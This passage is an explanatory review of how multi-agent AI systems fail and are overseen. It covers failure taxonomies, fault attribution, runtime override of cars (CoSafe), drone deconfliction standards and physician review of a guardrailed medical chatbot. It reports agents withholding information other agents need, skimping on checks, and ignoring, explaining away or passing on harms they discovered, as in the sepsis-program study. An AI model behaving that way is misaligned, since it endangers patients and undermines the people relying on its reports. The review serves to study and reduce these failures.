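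Some agents noticed a fault but could not resolve it. One request was for a 10% discount on orders over $100, capped at $5, although 10% of such an order is always more than $5. An agent could recognize this conflict and still have to guess, because some systems gave it no way to ask the user.

Jia and colleagues also show why detection and repair need separate measures. With DeepSeek-V3, MetaGPT's structural safeguards reacted to only 5.5% of invented facts. They repaired all of those, but the system kept only 23.3% of its tasks. A safety case that cited only the 100% repair rate would omit the faults that went undetected.

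Supervised teams appear much more resilient in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, which planted mistakes in agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchical team, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. In the hierarchical team, two agents below the leader also exchanged messages, so one could correct the other, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depended on one worker and one route. This difference suggests that "hierarchical" is too broad a label for predicting how well a team withstands faults. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector that corrected messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

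Even a working second route doesn't help if the receiving agent ignores the information sent through it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) reports that agents combining several inputs tend to drop requirements that only a minority of them contain. An agent could, for example, drop a radiology finding that contradicts three other reports. The paper also reports that the pattern of communication between agents explained 7% to 40% of the variation in whether information survived several hand-offs.

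Replacing a failed agent raises a similar problem. *MA-Mesh* (2026) proposes a system that detects a failed agent and brings in a substitute with the same role. A test should also check whether the substitute receives the failed agent's information, since a new pharmacist agent might not be told that its predecessor was waiting for a kidney test result.

A simulator can drop or delay the radio messages between connected cars, but the pattern of losses matters as much as the rate. As in the generals' example, if three copies of a message each have an independent 5% chance of being lost, all three disappear only once in 8,000 attempts. If the losses happen because a passing truck blocks all three copies together, they disappear once in 20 attempts, so a simulator that drops copies independently would understate the risk of losing all three by a factor of 400. The lane-change simulations of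 Molina-Masegosa and colleagues don't establish how cars cope with such losses, because nearly all the simulated negotiations succeeded.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

After a failure in ordinary use, investigators have to work out what went wrong from the trace, the record of the agents' messages and actions. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks deliberately injected faults in the same kind of trace that normal runs produce. Investigators can use such traces to test a diagnostic method, because they already know which fault it should find.

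Investigators need common names for the failures they find. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure by studying about 150 traces by hand. They then had OpenAI's o1 language model use these definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven systems for programming, mathematics and general office or web tasks.

| Group | Failure | Share of recorded failures |
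|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats a completed step | 15.7% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Coordination between agents | Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Assumes something instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
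| | Withholds information another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

Cemri and colleagues give an example of withheld information. A supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username must be a phone number, but reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor never asked for the correct format, and the logins kept failing.

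Withheld information makes up less than 1% of the recorded failures, whereas it was the main problem in HiddenBench. Different tasks probably explain most of the gap. HiddenBench gives every agent a private fact that the group needs, while the agents on a programming team can usually all read the same request and code. Withholding is also easy for annotators to miss, because they have to notice that an agent knew something and did not mention it.

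o1's labels are imperfect. On traces that people had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined traces with coordination failures, hoping to turn them into questions about what another agent knew. In 258 of the 423 traces in their first inventory, the "other agent" was only a program that ran code. Of 242 traces from other systems, 39 clearly involved one agent misjudging what another knew or intended. The coordination group is therefore a poor measure of how often agents misunderstand one another.

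The categories may also fit some organizations badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each system in the dataset shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Repeated steps and lost conversation history take a different form, or do not arise, when each agent keeps its own private record, as a hospital agent would when negotiating with an outside laboratory's agent.

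Still, the labels can guide repairs. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%. ChatDev's checks also often confirmed only that a program compiled, so a chess program could pass and still break the rules of chess. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised task success by 15.6%.

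### Naming the agent and the step

Classifying a failure does not show where it began. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. For instance, the summary that omitted the old scan of the man's aorta looked harmless until the second agent diagnosed a kidney stone.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues measured how well language models can trace such failures. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the decisive step. Newer models may do better, but at that accuracy an automatic diagnosis is only a suggestion about where to look and doesn't justify retraining or removing an agent.

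It is hard for people to establish which agent and step caused a failure by reading the trace afterwards. A newer test set, Who&When Pro, avoids this difficulty by using fault injection. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers start with a successful run, insert one error, and keep the run only if it then fails, so they know which agent and step caused the failure. The set contains 12,326 failed runs. But planted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones, and each run has only one cause, whereas real failures can have several. In Tolleson, for example, neither the crew's morning scan nor the launch of the second drone was enough by itself to cause the second collision.

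### Using the pattern of communication

Knowing how a team is organized helps an investigator decide where to look. In a chain, a fact may have been lost at a hand-off, while under an orchestrator the combined result may have gone unchecked. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAScope, a diagnostic system based on this idea. MAScope first works out from a trace who sends information to whom. It then gives a language model this pattern, how often each failure usually occurs in such teams, and a short description of their typical problems.

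Liu and colleagues first tested whether failures differ between patterns of communication, using 851 of Cemri and colleagues' traces. Their chi-square test compares the number of failures in each category, O, with the number E that would be expected if the pattern made no difference, and adds up (O − E)²/E over all the categories. In an invented example, chains and orchestrated teams each have 100 failures, and 60 of the 200 are lost facts. If the pattern made no difference, each group should have about 30 of them. If chains have 45 and orchestrated teams 15, and the other failures number 55 and 85, the total is

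15²/30 + 15²/30 + 15²/70 + 15²/70 = 21.4.

Chance alone would produce a total this large less than once in 100,000 times.

The real traces gave a total of 409.9, with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Failures differ between the groups, but the test cannot establish that communication causes the difference. All the chains came from ChatDev, all the orchestrated teams from a system called Magentic, and all the teams with a shared message pool from MetaGPT, so the groups also differ in their programs and instructions, and partly in their tasks. One run can also have several failures, so the counts are not independent and the probability should not be taken as exact.

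Liu and colleagues measured diagnosis with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of real failures it finds. A perfect score is 1, and the table gives the average over the 14 failure types.

| | Trace only | With the pattern of communication |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 851 natural traces | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| Larger model, 851 natural traces | 0.372 | 0.399 |
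| Smaller model, 961 traces with injected faults | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Larger model, 961 traces with injected faults | 0.320 | 0.356 |

On the natural traces, the added context doubled the smaller model's score, bringing it close to the larger model's. The score was almost as high, 0.346, when MAScope had to infer the pattern itself. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would cost about 6% as much as using the larger model for 1,000 traces from one team.

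The smaller model gained only 0.017 on injected faults, compared with 0.177 on natural traces. The larger model showed no such drop. The usual failure frequencies came from an earlier release of the same dataset, in which each pattern again largely corresponded to one system. Part of the smaller model's improvement may therefore have come from learning how MetaGPT tends to fail, which would not help much with a hospital's own system. Even the best score, 0.399, leaves many failures missed or misclassified.

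### Why teams checked less than single agents

Sometimes every agent does its assigned work and the team still fails because no agent was responsible for checking the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, using two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. In one software task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient data came from stored records, and none of the tasks involved real care or driving.

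The task deliberately set two goals that no program could meet together. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, so at least half of the sepsis cases go untreated. The purpose was to compare how a team and a single agent running on the same model would balance the goals.

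Each team had a manager and eight programmers. Each programmer wrote one part of the program, and the programmers could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about five for the other two models. On the other software task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A single agent's safety score is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of the same agents will behave.

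Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents act less because others could act. A single agent usually ran the finished program on patient data and saw which patients it missed, while programmers in a team often tested only their own parts. When team programmers did discover harm, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. This failure is hard to train away because agents usually should keep to their assigned tasks.

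A statistical analysis supports this explanation. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference shrank to four points after the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. But the study did not randomly assign agents to make these checks, and another language model identified them from the traces. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

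Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety, or telling them to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either. Group chat partly helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task but was unreliable elsewhere.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure that the complete program met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. Without a lead, a reviewer could approve or reject a colleague's part, but nobody was responsible for problems that arose only when the parts were combined. Results with a lead still varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document hardly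 affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in writing their own parts.

In the consulting tasks, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethical score of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above that of a single agent. Most newer models had a smaller gap to close between team and single-agent scores. All the tested models were Claude models, as was the model that scored them, so the remedy needs further tests before a hospital relies on it. It would be simple to try in a diagnostic chain, where one agent could have access to the full record and the authority to order another test.

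### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the hospital appoints such an agent and then runs 3,000 trials without a harmful failure. If failures are independent and each trial has probability p of one, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three estimates an upper bound on the rate of harmful failures by dividing three by the number of clean trials. For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean run that long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. At that bound, a hospital with 10,000 cases a day could still have up to ten harmful failures daily. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials. The trials must also resemble real cases, and the count starts again if the hospital changes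 a model or the connections between agents.

Shared causes of failure weaken the bound much further. Suppose a company runs 100 robotaxis for 30 days without a mass stoppage. That is 3,000 car-days, but a blackout or server failure would affect every car on the same day. For such events the company has only 30 trials, so the rule of three gives a bound of about one day in ten. Adding cars does not improve this bound, because it depends only on the number of days.

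The same problem arises when a hospital tests its agents with 3,000 questions about 30 patient records. If one missing page makes the agents wrong on every question about a patient, the test has only 30 independent chances to reveal that kind of failure. Adding patients would help far more than adding questions about the same 30.

A fleet would have to run for about 30 years without being stranded by a server failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once every ten years on average. Disconnecting the server in a simulator or on a closed course shows within minutes whether the cars clear the road, but not how often the server will fail.

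## Vehicles and drones that share their plans while operating

Tests before deployment cannot cover every mix of vehicles that will meet at a junction. Some designers therefore add a check during operation, in which vehicles share their plans and a computer looks for conflicts. These systems differ in how much the vehicles share and whether anyone may overrule them.

### Four classes of cooperation

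The engineering organization SAE sorts cooperative driving into four classes in its standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (current edition 2025).

| Class | What the sender transmits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing status | What is the case now | A car's position, or the colour of a traffic signal |
| Sharing intent | What the sender plans to do | A car's planned path, or the time of the next green light |
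| Seeking agreement | A proposal for a joint plan | A coordinated merge |
| Prescribing action | An instruction from an authorized body | A roadside computer directs a merge |

The classes differ mainly in what the receiver has to do. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives an example of shared status in which roadside equipment reports that a pedestrian is approaching a crosswalk. Each car then decides how to respond. A car can refuse a proposal, but it must follow a prescription if its designers built it to accept one in that situation. Waymo's cars may reject advice from remote assistants, so that advice is not a prescription in this sense.

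One maneuver can use several classes of cooperation. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside equipment gives the instructions while the merging cars exchange status messages or proposals.

### How CoSafe overrides unsafe cars

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, use the prescriptive class for runtime assurance, the kind of monitoring that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. Their system, CoSafe, runs on a roadside computer that has its own sensors and a detailed map of the area. It works in steps of a quarter of a second:

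1. Each participating car plans its path as usual. It then sends the computer its position, heading and speed, its planned path, and a view of the scene from above that a neural network has computed from its sensor data.
2. The computer merges these views with its own and predicts how everyone on the road will move over the next three seconds, including pedestrians and cars without radios. For participating cars, it uses the position and plan they reported.
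3. It checks for four hazards and lists the cars whose plans are unsafe.
4. It prepares several possible paths for each unsafe car, one of which is simply to brake, and picks a combination in which the cars do not conflict. It treats everyone else's movements as fixed.
5. It sends the chosen paths to the unsafe cars, which follow them.

The four hazards are:

- **Collision:** The computer draws a box around each road user and enlarges it by a safety margin. A car is unsafe if its box overlaps another at the same future moment.
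- **Stop signal:** A car's plan takes it into the zone of a red light or stop sign without stopping there.
- **Deadlock:** Stationary vehicles are waiting for one another in a circle.
- **Stalling:** A car stands still although no signal tells it to stop and it is not waiting for another road user.

Let pᵢ(t) be the path that car i planned for itself at time t, rᵢ(t) the path from the roadside computer, and U(t) the set of unsafe cars. The path that the car actually follows is

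eᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) if i is in U(t), and pᵢ(t) if it is not.

Wang and colleagues call this rule pass-through-or-override. The computer recomputes the list U(t) at every step and keeps a car on it for a short time after the car's last warning, so that small prediction errors do not switch control back and forth. CoSafe needs each car's plan but no information about how the car's software works.

### Two cars that each yield

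Suppose two cars approach a junction without signals, and their planned paths cross. If each car has its own safety monitor, both monitors detect the coming collision and both cars brake. Each car then waits for the other. Both acted safely, but neither has the view of the whole scene it needs to determine which should go first.

CoSafe first confirms that both cars have been standing still without a signal to obey. It then compares the paths they had planned just before stopping, because a stationary car's current plan covers only the spot where it stands and would not show the conflict. The earlier paths cross, so A and B are waiting for each other, and CoSafe puts both cars on the unsafe list.

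Next it compares the possible paths by penalty. A path gets a lower penalty if it stays close to the car's intended route and far from other traffic, and braking to a stop always gets the highest. In this invented example, the penalties are 0.4 for driving on, 0.9 for driving on slowly and 4 for stopping. A would reach the crossing point first, so CoSafe records that B has to yield.

| A | B | Total cost | Outcome |
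|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | 0.8 | Ruled out, because the cars would collide |
| drives on | drives slowly | 1.3 | Chosen |
| drives slowly | drives on | 1.3 | Ruled out, because A has priority |
| stops | stops | 8 | Possible, but the deadlock continues |

CoSafe keeps this order of priority in later steps. Otherwise a slight change in the predictions could reverse it while both cars were moving.

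As the first row shows, the cars cannot choose their paths separately, because each would pick the path best for itself and they would collide. Wang and colleagues tested a safety layer that made separate choices on a driving system called TCP and counted 82 collisions, compared with 21 when TCP had no safety layer. A layer that overrides several cars without coordinating them can therefore cause more collisions than having no layer. Choosing the paths jointly reduced collisions to two. Simpler ways of coordinating fell in between, with 18 collisions when cars chose in a fixed order of priority and 26 when conflicting cars braked for random periods.

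### Seven driving systems in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven driving systems in a simulator. Each of the 46 routes had two to eight automated cars on overlapping paths among ordinary vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. One of the systems, Autoware, has separate modules for perception and planning. Three are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a path, and one uses a language model. The other two, CoDriving and CoLMDriver, already used radio to share what the cars detected or to negotiate.

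The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each violation. A car that completes 90% of its route with a factor of 0.8 scores 72. CoSafe improved the score by 70.03% on average, but this figure averages relative gains, so the weakest systems affect it most. The score of VAD, one of the neural networks, rose 165%, from 30.85 to 81.60, while CoLMDriver's rose 14%. The average score rose about 54%, from 56 to 86.

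Violations fell by 87.80%, from 492 to 60. Wang and colleagues could also compare CoSafe with ARGUS for three of the systems. ARGUS, earlier work by several of the same researchers, monitors and overrides each car separately.

| TCP, UniAD and VAD together | No safety layer | ARGUS | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 296 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed stop signals | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlocks | 14 | 40 | 8 |
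| Stalled cars | 20 | 14 | 1 |

ARGUS prevented most collisions but nearly tripled the number of deadlocks, as the example of the two yielding cars would suggest. CoSafe reduced total collisions and total deadlocks, though VAD's deadlocks rose from one to five. Wang and colleagues explain that some cars were already too close together to avoid each other by driving forward. CoSafe cannot make a car reverse, so it stopped them all. Stopping is better than crashing, but the San Francisco blackout showed that stopped cars can block an ambulance.

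Cars at a real junction would come from different makers. When Wang and colleagues mixed TCP, UniAD and the language-model system on the same routes, CoSafe reduced violations from 79 to 17. This is good evidence that it can coordinate cars that plan differently. But in all the experiments, every car used the same neural network to compute its view from above, so makers would have to agree on a common format for those views before their cars could coordinate this way.

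To measure how well CoSafe identifies unsafe cars, Wang and colleagues used two shares. Precision, P, is the share of interventions that were necessary, meaning that a violation would have followed within three seconds. Recall, R, is the share of violations that an intervention preceded. The F₃ score combines them as

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R),

which gives recall much more weight. CoSafe's average precision was 0.836, its recall 0.943 and its F₃ score 0.930. If the precision and recall were swapped, the score would be only about 0.85. This weighting suits a safety check, because a missed collision is usually worse than a needless correction. Still, about one intervention in six was unnecessary, and each of those replaced a sound plan with one computed at the roadside.

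### Late and lost messages

Wang and colleagues also delayed or dropped the messages from the roadside computer to the cars, using only TCP.

| Condition | Driving score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 71.35 | 34 |
| CoSafe, every message on time | 92.42 | 3 |
| CoSafe, 250 milliseconds late | 90.03 | 8 |
| CoSafe, 500 milliseconds late | 83.05 | 12 |
| CoSafe, 30% of messages lost | 90.27 | 8 |

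CoSafe remained useful in every case. Losing 30% of messages did less harm than a half-second delay, probably because an unsafe car gets a new path at each step. If losses are independent, the chance of losing four messages in a row, which would leave the car without guidance for a second, is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Bursts of losses could do more harm. The test also didn't disrupt the cars' own reports to the computer.

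A car that receives no path follows its own plan, even if CoSafe has just classified that plan as unsafe. At the junction, car A could receive its instruction to go while car B misses its instruction to slow down. If each message independently has a 30% chance of being lost, exactly one of the two cars receives its message in 42% of steps. Letting a car proceed without a message is therefore the less careful default when messages can be lost.

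The computer could instead send every nearby car a short all-clear message at each step, and a car that received none for a second would slow down. If 5% of messages were lost independently, these losses alone would make a car slow down about once in 12 hours of driving within range. At 30%, this would happen more than once a minute, so the rule would be impractical unless the car waited longer before slowing.

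When CoSafe intervened, its computations took about 80 milliseconds on average, including 50 for preparing and choosing paths. The driving systems took between 169 milliseconds and 4.8 seconds to plan. CoSafe does add a delay, although Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't because it runs alongside the cars' own planning. The computer can check a plan only after the car has finished and sent it, so a correction arrives later than the plan by the computing time plus two radio transmissions. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.1 metres in 80 milliseconds and 7 metres in half a second.

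That is acceptable with a forecast of three seconds. The slowest driving system, CoLMDriver, is less reassuring because it took longer to produce a plan than the period CoSafe forecasts. On a real street, traffic would keep moving during that delay, whereas the simulator can pause until the plan is ready.

### If the roadside computer is wrong or absent

CoSafe is meant to keep a safe scene safe from one step to the next, provided that perception and prediction are accurate and tracking error stays within a known limit. Tracking error is the distance between the path a car should follow and the one it actually takes.

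The safety margin around each box has to absorb both kinds of error. Suppose the margin is half a metre on every side, so that two enlarged boxes that do not touch leave at least a metre between the cars. The cars cannot collide as long as

position error + tracking error < 0.5 metres

for each of them. A car that slides 0.7 metres on a wet road breaks this condition. So does a car that reports its position three metres off, and CoSafe would carry that mistake into every check, because it uses the positions that participating cars report. Wang and colleagues did not test position errors or a faulty roadside computer, so their results do not show how quickly CoSafe's benefit would shrink under either.

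If the roadside computer is absent, cars drive as they would anywhere else. This is tolerable as long as carmakers have not come to rely on the computer. But a blackout could shut off the computer and the traffic signals together, so the computer's help would disappear just when many cars needed it.

A wrong instruction is more dangerous than none because a car follows any path it receives, and CoSafe does not have the car check that path against its own sensor data. If the computer misses a cyclist, its path could replace a plan in which the car would have braked. One faulty computer could also misdirect several cars at once, whereas a fault in one car's software directly affects only that car.

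The stalling check also has a weakness, because it allows for few reasons to stand still. A car waiting for a school bus in the opposite lane has no red light or stop sign to obey, and the bus is not in its path. As Wang and colleagues define the check, CoSafe would treat this car as stalled and could send it past the bus, as a remote assistant's wrong answer did in Austin. CoSafe allows further rules, so its designers could add a check for school buses, but they would have to anticipate each case like this one.

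A more general safeguard would let a car override an instruction to move when its own sensors detect a danger, but still require it to follow an instruction to stop. This might disrupt the joint plan, but the computer could make a new one a quarter of a second later.

### Drones that settle conflicts before take-off

Operators of delivery drones can resolve many conflicts while the aircraft are still on the ground, a practice known as strategic deconfliction. The method for exchanging plans comes from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), or F3548 for short. Each operator works through a service supplier, a software system that files and compares flight plans. The exchange goes as follows:

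1. The supplier describes the flight as a chain of volumes of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. The volumes include room for wind and navigation errors.
2. It asks a shared discovery service which other suppliers have flights nearby. This service stores only each flight's approximate location and the contact details of its supplier.
3. It requests the full volumes from those suppliers and compares them with its own. Two flights conflict if any of their volumes share at least one point at the same time.
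4. If it finds no forbidden conflict, it registers the flight. Version numbers ensure that it has compared its plan with the current ones.

Suppose one company has registered a volume of airspace from 10:00:00 to 10:00:40, and another wants to use the same volume from 10:00:30 to 10:01:10. If both flights have equal priority and the regulator forbids overlaps, the first plan stands. The second company can leave more than ten seconds later, choose another height or route, or cancel. The F3548 standard covers how to detect the conflict, but the supplier decides how to resolve it.

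The first-come rule is simple, but a company that files many plans early could crowd out its competitors. The 2021 edition does not require fair access and only requires suppliers to log information for use in future rules. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the topics for the next edition.

Drones have a safe default that cars at a junction lack, because their flights are planned on the ground. If a supplier's software fails before take-off, it cannot activate the flight, so the drone stays where it is. Once the drone is in the air, the supplier marks its flight as nonconforming if position reports stop for longer than a set time or show the drone outside its volumes. The supplier then publishes the airspace where the drone may be and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights. If the drone does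 not recover in time, it enters a contingent state, after which the flight can only end. But F3548 does not require every supplier to provide these live alerts.

The standard also does not cover last-second avoidance, drones whose operators do not participate, or most crewed aircraft. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending largely on how many operators participate and how often drones leave their planned volumes of airspace.

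Almost every drone has to take part to cut collision risk a hundredfold. If a share q of drones takes part and flights mix at random, both drones in a potential collision take part with probability q². At 90% participation, the system covers only 81% of potential collisions. Even if it prevented all of those, 19% of the original risk would remain, about a fivefold reduction. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% participation.

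### Operations with several companies in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested parts of the standard before companies used it for deliveries. Its *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concluded that the standard should support deconfliction among several suppliers, but that the services could mature further only in real operations. The report also identified gaps, including how to monitor whether operators generally stay within their planned volumes.

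The agency's operational evaluation began in North Texas. According to the FAA, Zipline and Wing were the first commercial companies allowed to fly beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace, which they do below 400 feet (122 metres) by sharing their planned routes. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* reports that the resulting system included the monitoring that the field test had lacked, and that four companies received FAA letters of acceptance. A year into the programme, Unmanned Airspace counted 13 participants and operations in five states.

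The most detailed figures come from Flytrex, a delivery company that shares airspace with Wing near Dallas. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, relays the company's account of about 8,000 flights in January and February 2026. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, typically for more than ten hours a day. In the town of Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles (2.2 kilometres) from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex reports that the system separated all the flight plans, leaving no conflicts.

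These figures are good evidence that two competitors can exchange plans automatically, day after day, without their staff telephoning each other. They are weaker evidence about collisions. If Flytrex counts conflicts as F3548 defines them, a working system produces zero by design, because it rejects any flight whose plan overlaps another in a way the standard forbids. Better measures of the system's benefit would be the number of overlaps it found and resolved, and the number of times drones left their volumes or came close to each other.

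Even if zero conflicts meant zero close encounters and flights failed independently, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about one close encounter in 2,700 flights. At that rate, a network with 10,000 daily flights would have nearly four a day.

### The status of Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published its proposal for Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work such as package delivery, or a certificate for riskier operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. They could handle strategic deconfliction themselves or pay a supplier to do it. Under a companion rule, Part 146, the FAA would certify the companies that provide such data services, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

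The most disputed part of the proposal concerns crewed aircraft, which mostly do not take part in the exchange of drone plans. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to drones in many places, but not near airports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. A pilot can yield only to a drone they know about, and a small drone may be hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

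Better communication could help, but existing technology does not let drones and other aircraft communicate in both directions, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The proposal would require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had not identified further steps towards two-way communication and recommended that it do so.

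Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. By law, the agency had to issue it within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on 3 December. The rule operators eventually have to follow may therefore differ from the proposal.

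### Obstacles that have no flight plan

Deconfliction compares plans with each other, so it cannot find an obstacle that nobody has entered into the system. F3548 lets an authorized body report one by publishing a constraint, a volume of airspace with a start and end time. Suppliers pass the constraint on to any operator whose flight would cross it. A city could mark the air around a burning building this way. A construction company with a crane would first have to realize that drones used the route, and then get an authorized body to publish the constraint.

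The two drones that hit the crane in Tolleson were flying about nine minutes apart. Their planned volumes of airspace would probably not have overlapped in time, so both flights would have been approved even if their plans had been compared perfectly.

The roadside computer in CoSafe uses its own sensors as well as shared plans, so it can account for a pedestrian who has no radio. This works only if the pedestrian is within sensor range and the software recognizes them. Drone operators could get some of the same benefit by placing cameras along busy routes or letting building sites report cranes directly to suppliers.

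They could also use the live alerts in F3548 to hold later flights on a route where a drone has fallen silent.

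## Physicians who review the work of diagnostic agents

In medicine, the last check on a team of agents is usually a physician, who sees mainly what the agents pass on. The physician needs minutes, whereas CoSafe's roadside computer can correct an unsafe path within a fraction of a second. Review protects patients only if physicians correct more wrong answers than they introduce.

### An interview first, a physician later

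Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed a system around this check. Their guardrailed AMIE is a version of Google's medical chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. It may question patients but may not give them individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for their own case. Three agents divide the work, all running on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash:

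- The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, then drafts a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that help to separate them. At the end it summarizes what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
- The guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times.
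- The note agent writes down the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan. It then drafts a message to the patient.

A primary care physician later opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient and the physician don't have to be available at the same time.

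The patient's check of the summary resembles the last step of I-PASS, in which the incoming doctor restates the case. The transcript also lets the physician find facts that the note leaves out. Neither the check nor the transcript helps with a question that the dialogue agent never asked.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues selected 60 conditions and had a laboratory that designs clinical examinations write a scenario for each. Actors played each patient three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The primary care physicians typically had less than five years of experience, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants often work under a physician's supervision. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to hold back advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience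 then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others graded the results.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

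AMIE's lead probably began with the interview, where it covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. But the comparison favours AMIE, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

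The reviewing physicians improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the two human groups' diagnoses more often, in 12 and 10 cases, so review seems to help most when the draft is weak. Some of the harm to AMIE's notes may be in how they were presented. Reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis, which the graders may have wanted to see.

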